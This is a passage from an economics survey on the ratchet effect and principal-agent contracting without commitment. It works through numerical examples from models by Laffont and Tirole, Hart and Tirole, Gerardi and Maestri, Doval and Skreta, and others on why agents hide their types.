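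Linear pay is a restrictive assumption, and it causes much of the distortion in the example. A planner who can change only the bonus and the fixed sum cannot reward a firm specifically for revealing its productivity. The planner has to raise the bonus for every firm, which pushes the weak firm's output too high and gives the strong firm a larger rent than it needs.

Suppose instead that the planner offers the two packages described earlier, an output of 0.8 for a payment of 0.32 and an output of 2 for 1.16. A strong firm earns 0.16 from either. Taking the smaller one would also earn it a rent of 0.25 in the second year, worth 0.225 today. The planner can therefore get the strong firm to reveal itself by raising the payment for the larger package by 0.225, to 1.385. Neither type's first-year output changes. Welfare over the two years is 2.64, against 2.66 with full commitment, so the planner's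 inability to commit now lowers welfare by less than 1 per cent.

Freixas and colleagues extend their main finding to such packages. The weak firm's marginal cost in the first year is still at least as high as in the best one-year contract. Their argument covers only the strong firm's temptation to imitate the weak one, but when the two firms' productivities are close, the weak firm's temptation to imitate the strong one also matters. If the strong firm's productivity were 1.2 instead of 2, the planner would have to pay it about 0.746 for an output of 1.2 to make it reveal itself. A weak firm can produce that output at a cost of 0.72, so it would take the package, keep 0.026 and leave before the second year. The larger output would no longer prove that a firm is strong. A planner who could commit could avoid this by postponing part of the reward until the second year.

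Laffont and Tirole found the same complication when they solved their regulatory model for two types and general contracts. The constraints generally bind in both directions, and both types randomise in some equilibria. Laffont and Tirole could compute the best scheme only numerically. So general contracts may greatly reduce the loss when the types are far apart, but they do not restore the simple division into three cases.

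The older Soviet bonus lies between linear pay and a pair of packages. Freixas and colleagues find that, with two types of firm and a single year, the best such bonus beats the best linear scheme, and the newer Soviet scheme does no better than the older one. Over two years, strong firms may still hide their productivity under either Soviet scheme. The paper leaves open whether they have less to gain from hiding than under linear pay.

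### Two types, two years and no other employer

Assuming only two types may make revelation look easier than it is. A strong firm that wants to pass for weak has to imitate a firm half as productive, which is expensive. With many types, it could imitate one only slightly less productive, at almost no cost. Laffont and Tirole criticise the two-type model for this reason, and they find that with a continuum of types, no first-year scheme makes every firm reveal its productivity.

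Because the second year is the last, the planner can use what it learns only once, and the firm can collect the rent it protects only once. Giving the second period more weight than the first is a rough way to represent a longer future. At δ = 1.2, the planner in the example no longer tries to learn anything. Its best first-period bonus is 1.143, every strong firm hides, and welfare is 2.69. A real sequence of years would also give the planner repeated chances to revise its terms. *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2020) studies a relationship between a firm and a worker with no fixed end, and finds that gradual revelation disappears as the parties become very patient. Depending on its initial belief, the firm then either never learns the worker's type or dismisses the unproductive worker at once.

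A strong firm that reveals itself loses its whole rent only because it can deal with no one but the planner. If another buyer would bid for a firm known to be strong, the planner would have to leave it part of the surplus, and hiding would be less attractive. The planner also deals with only one firm. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) shows that a principal with many agents has a reason to treat well those who reveal themselves, since exploiting them would discourage the others from doing so.

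Competition between principals does not necessarily remove the ratchet effect. In *On the Ratchet Effect with Product Market Competition*, Bisceglia and Piccolo (2025) analyse a two-period industry in which each firm's owner offers short-term contracts to a manager who privately knows the firm's costs. They find semi-separating equilibria in which owners, as well as managers, randomise. Total output need not grow over time, even though some owners learn their manager's type early.

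## Why full revelation fails

The 1988 model by Laffont and Tirole has a continuum of types, so almost every firm has a slightly less efficient neighbour that is easy to imitate. A firm carries out a project in each of two years, at a cost of

c = β − e.

The firm's type β, its inefficiency, is what the project would cost without any effort, and e is the amount by which the manager reduces that cost. As before, the regulator sees only the cost c, reimburses it and pays a fee s on top. The manager's payoff is s − ψ(e), where ψ(e) is the disutility of effort and rises at an increasing rate. Each year's contract sets the fee for every possible cost in that year alone. The firm can quit at any time and get zero.

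In the earlier example of the regulated firm, β was either 20 or 22 million and ψ(e) = e²/8. Suppose instead that β can take any value between 20 and 22. An effort of 4 is still efficient, so a regulator that knew β would ask for a cost of β − 4 and pay a fee of 2.

Under a standard condition on the distribution of types, the best one-year contract reveals the firm's type by leading each type to deliver at a different cost. For example, these costs run from 16 for the most efficient firm to 19 for the least efficient when all values of β are equally likely and λ, the extra social cost of each unit of public money, is 1. Laffont and Tirole prove that when a second year follows, no first-year schedule can separate all the types.

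### A small loss today and a larger gain tomorrow

If a schedule separated the firm's possible types, the regulator would know β by the end of the first year and would leave the firm no surplus in the second.

Suppose a firm has β = 21 and faces a schedule under which the fee falls by one million for each extra million of cost. This year, its best choice is an effort of 4, which gives a cost of 17. If it instead delivers at 17.1, as a firm with β = 21.1 would, it loses 0.1 in fees and saves 0.09875 in effort, a net loss of 0.00125. Next year the regulator believes that β is 21.1, asks for a cost of 17.1 and pays 2. The firm can meet that target with an effort of 3.9 and keep the 0.09875 it saves. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, that gain is worth 0.089 today, about 71 times the loss. If the firm imitated one whose β was only 0.01 higher, the gain would be about 720 times the loss.

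A firm that imitates one less efficient by d loses d²/8 this year and gains δ(d − d²/8) next year. As d shrinks, the loss falls much faster than the gain. The loss is second-order because the firm would otherwise choose its best cost for this year, and a small change near a maximum has little effect on the payoff.

A regulator might try to stop this with a steeper schedule that punishes higher costs. But a steeper schedule also tempts firms to imitate their more efficient neighbours. To see the conflict, let s(β) and c(β) be the fee and the cost of type β in the first year. If type β moves from its own terms towards those of a slightly less efficient firm, its first-year payoff changes at the rate

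g(β) = s′(β) + ψ′(β − c(β))·c′(β).

The move also gives the firm a second-year surplus at the rate δ, because the marginal disutility of effort is 1 at the efficient level. The firm will decline to move only if g + δ ≤ 0.

If type β instead imitates a slightly more efficient type, its first-year payoff changes at the rate −g. The regulator then overestimates its efficiency and offers second-year terms on which it would lose money. The firm quits and earns zero in the second year, the same as if it had been honest. Honesty is therefore optimal only if g is at least zero. But g must also be at most −δ, which is impossible if the firm cares about the future at all (δ > 0).

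The argument uses derivatives, so Laffont and Tirole first show that they exist. Adding the incentive constraints of any two types shows that the less efficient type must have the higher cost. Therefore c(β) only rises and s(β) only falls, so both have derivatives almost everywhere. The contradiction arises at almost every β, so there is no range of types, however narrow, over which every firm reveals itself.

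### Taking the money and running

The proof depends on the firm's freedom to quit. If it had to stay, imitating a more efficient neighbour would cost it δ per unit next year, and a schedule with g = −δ would deter imitation in both directions. Laffont and Tirole make the same comparison with the classic signalling models, in which the loss from looking slightly worse equals the gain from looking slightly better, so separation is possible. They also report that Baron and Besanko found separation feasible in a later model, where the firm commits to stay and the regulator must treat it fairly.

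An example with two types of firm shows how the freedom to quit prevents full revelation. Suppose that in the first year the regulator asks a strong firm (β = 20) for a cost of 16 and a weak one (β = 22) for 18. A strong firm that delivers at 18 earns 1.5 this year and another 1.5 next year, worth 1.35 today. To make it reveal itself, the regulator must let it earn 2.85 after the cost of its effort, which requires a fee of 4.85. A weak firm can also deliver at 16, with effort that costs it 4.5. It would collect the 4.85, keep 0.35 and quit before the regulator could ask for the same cost the next year at a fee of 2.

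Economists call this strategy "take the money and run". Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015), in *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement*, describe a version in which a high-cost seller trades large volumes at high prices early on and then breaches the contract. In *Turning the Ratchet*, the principal deals with many agents and can deter the strategy by spreading the reward over several periods. A regulator with one firm and short-term contracts has to pay the whole reward at once.

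In the example, the fee for a cost of 16 must be at least 4.85 to attract the strong firm and at most 4.5 to keep the weak one away. No fee meets both conditions, so the regulator has to move the two costs further apart. With costs of 16 and 18.7, a fee of exactly 4.5 meets both. The strong firm is then indifferent between revealing itself and posing as weak, and the weak firm is indifferent between its own terms and taking the strong firm's fee. Both incentive constraints bind, whereas in a one-year contract only the strong firm's does.

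With more types, every pair of neighbours needs such a gap. If neighbours differ by d, their costs must differ by at least 4δ(1 − d/8). The table shows this minimum for evenly spaced types between 20 and 22, with δ = 0.9 and all amounts in millions.

| Number of types | Difference between neighbours | Smallest gap between their costs | Smallest range of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.70 | 2.7 |
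| 3 | 1.0 | 3.15 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.38 | 13.5 |
| 11 | 0.2 | 3.51 | 35.1 |

If the regulator knew the types, costs would span only 2 million in every row. With eleven types, separation requires a range of costs wider than the cost of the project itself. Laffont and Tirole prove the general result that separation may be feasible with finitely many types, but the costs it requires go to plus or minus infinity as the number of types grows. Any large number of types therefore creates the difficulty, and a continuum only makes it more severe. Laffont and Tirole also consider a firm whose type changes very slightly between the two years. Whenever separation is possible in that case, the regulator would do better to set one cost target for everyone.

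### What the pooling contracts look like

In the example with a continuum of types, the best common target is a cost of 17.5. The fee is 2.53, which just covers the effort of the least efficient firm. After the first year the regulator knows no more than before, so in the second year it offers the best one-year contract.

| Firm's inefficiency β | Effort in year 1, common target | Effort in year 2, best one-year contract |
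|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 21 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 22 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

The most efficient firm slacks in the first year, as expected from the ratchet effect. The least efficient firm exerts more than the efficient effort of 4, because the regulator sets a demanding target to limit how much the others slack. Average effort is 3.5 in both years. Laffont and Tirole find the same pattern whenever ψ is quadratic and all types are equally likely, so the ratchet effect can prevent all learning without reducing average effort.

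Pooling also need not lower welfare much. The common target yields about 0.19 million less first-year welfare than the best one-year contract, whereas the regulator's ignorance of β lowers welfare by about 0.92 million a year even with full commitment. Since the regulator can always choose the common target, its inability to commit lowers welfare by at most about 0.19 million here.

The loss from pooling falls with the square of the range of types. If β ran only from 21.8 to 22, the loss would be about 0.002 million. But the gap between cost levels that separation requires approaches 4δ, or 3.6 million, as neighbouring types become more alike. So when types differ little, a second cost level would have to be far from the efficient level for the firms that chose it.

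Laffont and Tirole conclude that for a narrow enough range of types, only two kinds of outcome can do better than the best common target. In one, nearly all firms deliver at the same cost. In the other, which they call infinite reswitching, two costs lie close together and the types that choose one alternate endlessly with the types that choose the other. They construct an example in which the most efficient firms choose the lower cost and the rest, who are indifferent, randomise in proportions that keep them indifferent. They could not prove that a common target is better than every such arrangement.

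With a wider range of types, the regulator may be able to sort firms into bands, each with its own cost. With quadratic ψ, the costs of any two bands must differ by at least δ divided by the curvature of ψ, which is again 3.6 million in the example. Some first-year schedules produce neither bands nor a single common cost.

Similar groups appear in relational contracts, informal agreements that each side keeps because it values the relationship. Malcomson's *Relational Incentive Contracts With Persistent Private Information* (2016) shows that these contracts also cannot fully separate a continuum of lasting types if the parties leave no joint gains unused once the type is known. Malcomson's *Grouping agents with persistent types* works out the finest grouping that such contracts allow, and notes that employers divide staff into grades and that Toyota places its suppliers in a few categories.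 Coarse groups may split into finer ones over time.

### The revelation principle without commitment

The revelation principle lets a designer consider only contracts under which agents report their type truthfully. Its proof replaces any contract with one in which the agent reports a type and the contract then carries out that type's best response to the original. An agent gains nothing by lying, because lying only selects another type's response, which the agent could have chosen under the original contract but did not.

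This replacement changes what the principal knows. Several types may have responded alike under the original contract, so the principal could not tell them apart, but under the new one it learns the agent's type. This makes no difference if the principal has full commitment, because it has already fixed what it will do with the report. Without commitment, the principal acts on what it learns, and the agent no longer wants to tell the truth. Laffont and Tirole describe their impossibility result as an extreme illustration of this general failure.

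Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, showed that part of the theorem survives. The principal can still ask the agent for its type, and truth-telling is still one of the agent's best strategies, but the agent may not always tell the truth. The strong firms that randomised in the two-type linear model are an example. The result covers a single agent, and a working-paper version, Bester and Strausz's *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, indicates that it does not extend to several.

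A later paper, *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (Bester and Strausz, 2003), studies contracts in which the agent reports to a device that garbles the report before the principal sees it. In its example, an employer can commit to a wage but not to the speed of work, y. The worker is equally likely to be the less productive type, whose output is worth 10y − y², or the more productive type, whose output is worth 10y − y²/4. The work costs them y²/5 and y²/6 respectively.

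Once the wage is settled, the employer ignores the worker's discomfort when it sets the speed. It chooses 5 if it knows the worker is less productive and 20 if it knows the worker is more productive. A speed of 12 would maximise the joint surplus with a more productive worker, so 20 is wasteful, and the employer has to pay for it in advance through a higher wage. The employer therefore gains from being unsure which type of worker it has hired.

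| How the employer learns the type | Employer's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The worker always reports truthfully to the employer | 26.25 |
| The less productive worker lies half the time | 27.5 |
| The worker reports truthfully to a noisy device | 28.7 |
| The employer can also commit to the speed | 40.1 |

When the less productive worker lies half the time, the employer sets a speed of 10 after a report of high productivity. The best device passes on reports of high productivity unchanged and changes about one in five reports of low productivity to high. It does better than lying because a worker who randomises has to be indifferent between the two reports, while with the device only the worker's average payoff matters. The less productive worker gains about 1 when the message is accurate and loses about 4 when it is garbled, so the contract has to prevent the worker from quitting after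 a garbled message.

Doval and Skreta (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, turned this idea into a general replacement for the revelation principle. It applies to one agent with a lasting type, over any number of periods, with either countably many types or a continuum. In each period the agent privately reports its type to a device, which publishes a belief about the type and sets the period's terms based on that belief. The principal can achieve any equilibrium outcome using only such devices, with the agent always taking part and reporting truthfully.

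In the linear model's semi-separating outcome, for example, 55 per cent of strong firms revealed themselves, and the planner thought any other firm 69 per cent likely to be weak. A device can produce the same result by publishing a belief after each firm's report. If the firm reports "weak", the device always publishes "69 per cent weak". If the firm reports "strong", the device publishes "certainly strong" 55 per cent of the time and "69 per cent weak" otherwise.

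The designer then finds the best contract by choosing how much it will learn. The agent must be willing to take part and to tell the truth, and the published beliefs must average out to the initial one. Whatever the principal offers later must also be its best choice given the belief it then holds. This last condition is needed because the principal cannot commit to its later offers. Doval and Skreta explain that using beliefs as messages avoids an infinite regress. If a message instead recommended a whole sequence of future terms, then in a relationship without a fixed end those terms would depend on further messages, and so on forever.

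Liu and Yu (2024), in *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication*, adapt the method to a mediator that can make an informed party destroy money. The receiver sees the amount destroyed before acting and may learn from it. Doval and Smolin (2025), in *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, study the reverse problem, in which the designer has private information and keeps its mechanism fixed, and agents learn that information by playing repeatedly. A seller that knows the state of demand could use this knowledge to take a buyer's whole surplus in a single encounter, but not from a buyer who learns the state from her allocations. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, studies a related problem, asking which kind of commitment matters to a principal that cannot pay the agent but can inspect it at a cost. The principal inspects some types at random under full commitment,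 but its best equilibrium under limited commitment uses no random inspection.

### Whether richer contracts would end the pooling

One could object that the pooling is caused by the kind of contracts Laffont and Tirole allowed. Their regulator sees exactly which cost the firm has chosen, and as Doval and Skreta point out, most later work considered only contracts in which the principal observes the agent's message directly.

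The restriction affects the results. In an earlier model by Skreta, a seller of a durable good could do no better than post a price in each of two periods. Doval and Skreta show that with their wider class of contracts, the seller can earn more by combining posted prices with a form of rationing. Noisy devices can also change which incentive constraints bind. Bester and Strausz find that, under an assumption about how the types' preferences differ, only the usual constraints matter, which stop each type from imitating its neighbour on one side.

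But no device can make full revelation possible in Laffont and Tirole's setting. Suppose a device assigned costs and fees at random after each report, and the regulator still learned every firm's type. Each firm would expect no surplus in the second year, and it could still quit. With quadratic ψ, the minimum gaps in the earlier table would apply to neighbouring firms' average costs, and with a continuum of types no finite range of average costs could contain all those gaps. The firm can report truthfully to the device only because the device withholds part of the report from the regulator. In the employer's case, the best device raises the payoff from 27.5 to 28.7, still far below the 40.1 available with full commitment.

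The objection has more force when a long-term contract binds the parties unless both agree to change it. In *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026) design a contract that achieves the full-commitment outcome in a standard model of this kind. The agent receives private signals that become verifiable only when the contract is carried out, and she can use them to punish the principal for proposing new terms. Attar and colleagues add that existing smart-contract techniques could implement this contract without an outside enforcer. The punishment works because the original contract is still in force when the principal makes its new offer. Under short-term contracts, the firm has no such contract in the second year.

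## Long relationships and renegotiated contracts

Each year added to a relationship increases what an agent loses by revealing its type. Under short-term contracts, the principal must still compensate the agent for the whole loss at once, and a rental example shows how soon this becomes impossible.

This example uses made-up numbers in the set-up of Hart and Tirole's *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988). A seller (the principal) owns a machine that costs nothing to rent out. A buyer (the agent) values each period's use at either 3 or 1, and only the buyer knows which. The two values are equally likely, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Each period, the seller names a rent, and the buyer either pays it or goes without the machine. A seller with full commitment would charge 3 every period and rent only to high-value buyers, earning 1.5 a period on average, compared with 1 from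 renting to everyone.

### From two periods to three

Suppose the relationship lasts two periods. If the high-value buyer reveals itself in the first, the seller will charge it 3 in the second and leave it no surplus. If it refuses and passes for a low-value buyer, it will rent at 1 in the second period and gain 2, worth 1.8 today. It therefore accepts any first-period rent up to 3 − 1.8 = 1.2. A low-value buyer refuses 1.2, so the types separate. The seller earns 2.40, slightly more than the 2.35 it would get by charging 1 in the first period and 3 in the second.

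With three periods, a buyer who passes for low-value rents at 1 in both later periods. For a high-value buyer this is worth 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42, more than the 3 it gets from using the machine today, so it would reveal itself only at a rent of −0.42, meaning the seller would have to pay it to take the machine. A low-value buyer would accept that offer too, because it would gain 1.42 today and lose nothing later, since it never earns a surplus in later periods. Both types would accept, so the seller cannot separate them in the first period.

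The seller can still persuade some high-value buyers to reveal themselves. Half of them would accept a first rent of 1.38 if they expected the seller to ask 1.2 after a refusal. But this earns the seller only 2.91 over the three periods, compared with 3.16 from renting to everyone at 1 in the first period and separating the types in the second. In a ten-period relationship, the seller charges 1 for the first eight periods, learns nothing about buyers' types during that time, and asks for 1.2 only in the ninth.

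Hart and Tirole prove in general that, with short-term rentals, if δ is above ½ and the relationship is long, the seller charges the low-value buyer's valuation until close to the end, no matter how likely it thinks a high value is. Buehler, Epper and colleagues explain why in *Dynamic Pricing in Bilateral Relationships* (2024). A high-value buyer who accepts a rent above 1 gains less than 2 now and nothing afterwards. A high-value buyer who refuses can gain 2 in almost every later period, which in a long relationship is worth about 2δ/(1 − δ). That is 18 in the example, and it exceeds 2 whenever δ is above ½.

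Pooling is efficient in this model because both types of buyer value the machine at more than it costs to provide. The seller's lack of commitment only moves surplus to the high-value buyer. The result also requires the seller to recognise its customer. Liang points out in a course handout, also titled *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, that a seller who rents to anonymous buyers earns as much as it would with full commitment. The seller cannot raise the rent for a buyer it does not recognise, so buyers have no reason to hide a high value.

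### Selling instead of renting

Now suppose the seller sells the machine outright, so a buyer can use it in every period after buying it, including the first. With three periods, the seller first asks 4.71. The machine is worth 8.13 to a high-value buyer, who gains 3.42 by buying at once. It would gain the same amount by waiting one period and paying 1.9, the price the seller would then set. A low-value buyer waits, because three periods of use are worth only 2.71 to it.

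The types separate at once, even though the high-value buyer needs the same surplus of 3.42 as before. Under short-term rentals, the seller had to provide this surplus within one period, and a low-value buyer could take it and then stop renting. In a sale, much of the surplus comes from using the machine in later periods, which is worth less to a low-value buyer.

The seller still earns less than it would with commitment. Once high-value buyers have bought, only low-value ones remain, so the seller cuts the price. High-value buyers expect this cut and refuse to pay much more than the later price. The Coase conjecture, proposed by the economist Ronald Coase in 1972, is that a seller of a durable good loses its monopoly power in this way if it cannot commit to future prices. The loss grows with patience. If the machine lasted for ever, the first price at δ = 0.9 would be 12, 20 per cent above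 the low-value buyer's valuation of 10. At δ = 0.99 it would be 102, 2 per cent above that buyer's valuation of 100, while a seller with commitment would charge 300.

The conjecture depends on whether the seller eventually wants to serve every buyer. Gretschko and Wambach's *Contract Design with Limited Commitment* shows that if the lowest valuation exceeds the seller's cost, as it does here, the seller can charge at most that valuation when negotiations can continue without delay or cost. If the lowest valuation is below the seller's cost, the seller can still charge the monopoly price.

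### Long-term contracts that both sides can replace

Hart and Tirole also study a long-term rental contract that the two sides can renegotiate. They find that the best such contract is closely related to the sale of a durable good without commitment, and Liang's handout gives the same profit for both. In the example, the seller offers three periods of use for a total of 4.71. After a high-value buyer signs, the seller would like to raise the price but needs the buyer's consent, so the buyer can safely reveal its high value.

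Renegotiation nevertheless prevents the seller from earning the full-commitment profit. To get 3 a period from high-value buyers, the seller would have to promise never to rent to anyone who refuses. But after a refusal, the seller knows that the buyer's valuation is 1, and both sides can gain from a new contract at or just below that price. *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* explains more generally that the parties' objectives change as they learn. For instance, a contract may balance sharing risk against producing efficiently, and the parties no longer want the same balance once they know how the risk turned out.

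The table gives the seller's profit in the example for relationships of three and ten periods.

| Arrangement | Three periods | Ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 4.07 | 9.77 |
| Sale without commitment, or a long-term rental contract open to renegotiation | 3.21 | 7.01 |
| Short-term rentals to a buyer the seller recognises | 3.16 | 6.73 |
| A rent of 1 in every period | 2.71 | 6.51 |

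A long-term contract is worth more in a longer relationship because it lets the seller separate the types at the start, whereas with short-term rentals the seller has to wait until the last two periods. But even with a long-term contract, most of the gap to full commitment remains.

Economists call a contract renegotiation-proof if the principal, given what it has learned, cannot offer a replacement that it prefers, that the agent would accept, and that would itself last. Gretschko and Wambach use this definition to show that the outcome depends on how many types there are. Suppose a buyer of type θ values quality q at θq and providing it costs q²/2, so the efficient quality is θ. Both sides have signed a contract for quality 1, whatever the buyer's type.

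If θ is either 1 or 2, this contract will not last. The seller can profit by offering a quality of 2, which costs it 1.5 more to provide, for an additional payment of just under 2. Only the buyer with θ = 2 will accept. If θ can take any value between 1 and 2, an offer that gives every buyer its efficient quality must charge exactly what each improvement costs, since otherwise some buyers would choose a different quality. The seller gains nothing from such an offer, so a contract that pools many types can survive.

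With a continuum of types, the best renegotiation-proof contracts sort buyers into groups and give the efficient quality only to the lowest type in each. A seller with full commitment would offer every type a different contract, and only the highest type would get its efficient quality. With discrete types and a principal whose costs do not depend on the agent's type, only efficient contracts are renegotiation-proof. Gretschko and Wambach do not say which assumption is more realistic, but they warn that the choice between them matters when the principal lacks commitment.

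### Keep everyone or dismiss the unproductive

Gerardi and Maestri return to short-term contracts, in a relationship with no fixed end. Pooling is wasteful in their model because the efficient work depends on the agent's type. In a constructed example, a worker makes a good of quality q, between 0 and 1, worth 60q − 25q² to the firm. The good costs a productive worker 10q to make and an unproductive one 20q, and either worker bears a further cost of 1 per period while employed. The efficient quality is 1 for the productive worker and 0.8 for the unproductive one. If the firm knew the worker's type and paid just enough to cover the worker's costs, it would earn 24 per period from the productive worker or 15 from the unproductive one. Each period the firm offers a menu of contracts, and a worker who rejects all of them leaves for good.

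Suppose the firm tries to employ both types and have them choose different contracts. From the next period on, it would pay 17 for a quality of 0.8 to a worker it believed unproductive. A productive worker could do that job at a cost of 9 and keep 8 a period, which at δ = 0.9 is worth 72 today. It will therefore reveal that it is productive only if its own contract gives it a gain of at least 72 in the first period. But fulfilling that contract would cost an unproductive worker at most 10 more than it costs a productive one, so an unproductive worker could accept it, keep at least 62 and quit.

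The firm can separate the workers this way only if δ is at most 1/(1 + q), where q is the unproductive worker's efficient quality. Here the limit is about 0.56. If the parties are impatient enough, the firm can screen workers in stages. The unproductive worker takes one contract and the productive worker randomises between two, until the firm knows which type it has.

A patient firm has two simple options. It can pay 17 for a quality of 0.8 in every period, which keeps both types, reveals nothing about the worker and earns the firm 15 a period. Or it can offer 11 for a quality of 1. An unproductive worker would lose 10 by accepting and leaves at once, so the firm earns 24 a period if the worker is productive and nothing otherwise. The second option is better if the probability that the worker is productive is above 15/24, or 0.625. Gerardi and Maestri prove that as the parties become more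 patient, every equilibrium approaches whichever option is better.

| Probability that the worker is productive | Best plan with full commitment | Profit per period | Patient limit without commitment | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Employ both, at qualities 1 and 0.6 | 16.0 | Employ both at quality 0.8 | 15.0 |
| 0.7 | Employ both, at qualities 1 and 0.33 | 17.3 | Dismiss the unproductive worker | 16.8 |
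| 0.8 | Dismiss the unproductive worker | 19.2 | Dismiss the unproductive worker | 19.2 |

A firm that could commit fully would dismiss the unproductive worker only if the probability were above 0.75. Between 0.625 and 0.75, that worker loses the job only because the firm cannot commit. The firm loses fairly little, but dismissal eliminates the 15 a period that the worker could have produced.

Gerardi and Maestri's proof shows why a patient firm cannot do better by learning gradually. Once a worker accepts a contract that convinces the firm that dismissing unproductive workers is worthwhile, a productive worker earns almost nothing from then on. If unproductive workers stayed for long, a productive worker would need a very large payment to accept that contract, and unproductive workers would take the payment and quit. Any offer that moves the firm's belief this far must therefore end the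 relationship with unproductive workers almost at once.

This also rules out gradual learning when the firm's initial belief is below 0.625. The belief could rise only in small steps, because a jump well past that level would mean the firm was dismissing unproductive workers when it could earn more by keeping everyone. By Bayes' rule, a productive worker is more likely than an unproductive one to raise the belief to the level at which the productive worker's surplus disappears. The productive worker would do better to behave like an unproductive one and keep earning 8 a period, so the firm would learn nothing.

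The result depends on the rule that a worker who rejects every offer cannot return. Gerardi and Maestri also consider a worker who can refuse and stay available. Such a worker can hold out for good pay even after the firm knows its type, because accepting a poor offer would lead to more poor offers, while refusing preserves the better terms. Because the worker can keep earning a surplus after revealing its type, the firm does not have to compensate it all at once. If the parties are patient enough, almost any division of the gains can be an equilibrium, including one that brings the firm close to its full-commitment profit. Hart and Tirole's buyer can also refuse and return, but the relationship in their model has a last period. Holding out in that period has no later benefit, so the threat to hold out fails there and, by backward induction, in every earlier period.

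### Learning in bad times

Hart and Tirole's seller and Gerardi and Maestri's firm face the same conditions in every period. In the rental example, the types separate only near the end, when the buyer loses little enough by revealing its type. In *Progressive Learning*, Acharya and Ortner (2017) let the value of the agent's work vary from period to period, and both sides can observe it. The agent's cost stays the same, and the principal still offers pay for one period at a time.

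In a constructed example, working for a period costs the agent either 1 or 3. The work is worth 5 to the principal in good times and 2 in bad times, so a high-cost agent should work only in good times. Each period, good times end with probability 0.2 and bad times with probability 0.1, and δ is 0.8.

A low-cost agent that passes for high-cost earns a rent of 2 in each good period and nothing in a bad one. It therefore gains 2N by hiding its type, where N is the expected number of good periods ahead, discounted to the present. In bad times N is 0.91, so a low-cost agent will reveal itself for pay of 1 + 2 × 0.91 = 2.82. A high-cost agent refuses anything below 3, so the types separate. In good times N is 2.18 and the required pay is 5.36, which a high-cost agent would also accept. This kind of separation requires N to be below 1.

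The principal pays 2.82 for work worth only 2, but the offer is still profitable. The 1.82 above the low-cost agent's cost equals what the principal can expect to save later by paying that agent 1 instead of 3 in good times. The principal also gains the low-cost agent's work in bad times, which is worth more than it costs. Since bad times are certain to come, the principal eventually learns the agent's type. From then on it pays exactly the agent's cost, which is the best it could have done had it always known the type. Acharya and Ortner extend this to any finite number of types, provided that for each cost level there are times when an agent with that cost should work, one with the next higher cost should not, and prospects are poor enough for the two to separate.

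If prospects are too good, the principal never learns the agent's type. For example, if bad times ended with probability 0.2, N would be 1.54 even in a bad period, and a low-cost agent would never work in bad times, although its work would be worth 1 more than it costs. Concealment did not reduce efficiency in Hart and Tirole's rental model, but here it wastes output in every bad period.

Early luck can also have permanent effects. Suppose a lasting boom will eventually begin. If bad times come first, the principal learns that a low-cost agent has low costs and pays it 1 throughout the boom. Otherwise, the principal pays the same agent 3 forever. Acharya and Ortner note that their model fits evidence that workers produce more after a recession and that recessions depress pay for a long time, although other mechanisms could produce both patterns.

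Their agent can refuse work and stay, but they consider only equilibria in which the principal always gets the best terms consistent with how it will behave later, so they do not rely on the kind of threat that helps Gerardi and Maestri's worker when it can return. The principal's gain comes from bad times, when an agent has little to lose by revealing itself.

### When the buyer's value changes

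An agent whose type changes over time has less reason to hide it, but *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (Banchio and Yang, 2021) finds that this does not benefit the principal. In the paper's model, a seller offers a buyer one item in each of two periods. At the start of each period, the buyer privately learns how much it values that period's item, and a higher first value makes a higher second value more likely. The seller can adjust the second price based on what the buyer did in the first period. Under some technical conditions, the seller never earns more in equilibrium than it would by posting both prices in advance.

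They illustrate the reason with a buyer whose value in each of two periods is drawn independently and uniformly between 1 and 2. Without discounting, a seller who posts prices in advance does best to charge 1 each time and earns 2 in total. A seller with full commitment can earn more by asking 1.5 for the first item and promising to charge 1 for the second if the buyer accepts, but 2 if it refuses. The second item is worth 1.5 to the buyer on average, so the right to buy it at 1 is worth 0.5. Every buyer therefore accepts, and the seller earns 2.5.

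The seller gains by rewarding a purchase with a lower price later. But when values persist, a purchase suggests a high value, so a seller without commitment would raise the later price instead. Since it cannot make the second price lower after a purchase than after a refusal, it does best to charge the same second price in either case, which it can do by posting that price in advance. Banchio and Yang contrast this with Kennan's earlier finding that a seller does learn in equilibrium when the buyer's value is persistent but not permanent. Their result implies that such learning does not make the seller better off than posted prices would.

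Banchio and Yang acknowledge that posting prices in advance also requires some commitment, but they argue that a fixed price is easier to maintain than a loyalty scheme. Their result also depends on limiting what the seller may believe after an unexpected move. Without that limit, the seller could respond to an unexpected refusal by assuming that the buyer has a high value, which would justify the high price it could not otherwise promise.

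The main premise is that a buyer who values one item highly tends to value the next one highly too. Suppose instead that each buyer values one item at 2 and the other at 1, and that either item is equally likely to be the one worth 2. Posting a price of 2 for each item earns the seller 2 on average. If the seller asks 2 for the first item and the buyer accepts, the seller learns that the second is worth only 1 to this buyer and wants to charge 1 for it. If the buyer refuses, the seller wants to charge 2 for the second. The seller earns 2.5 on average without committing to future prices, and the buyer has no reason to hide its value. Banchio and Yang find that dynamic pricing can also benefit the seller when the two items are substitutes, so that buying the first lowers the value of the second.

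## Boosting performance to hide a bad type

In Gerardi and Maestri's model, the firm sees exactly what its worker delivers. If a principal instead relies on a noisy measure of performance, an agent that fears dismissal can spend resources to make the measure look better.

*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with an investor as the principal and a startup as the agent. Only the startup knows whether it is good or bad. The investor wants to keep funding a good startup and drop a bad one, while the startup wants the funding to last as long as possible. The investor only decides whether to continue the relationship, whereas the regulators and planners in the earlier models changed its terms.

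### The performance measure and the payoffs

The investor watches a running total X, such as the number of subscribers. Over a short time dt, the total changes by

- μ·dt + noise if the startup is good,
- α·μ·dt + noise if the startup is bad.

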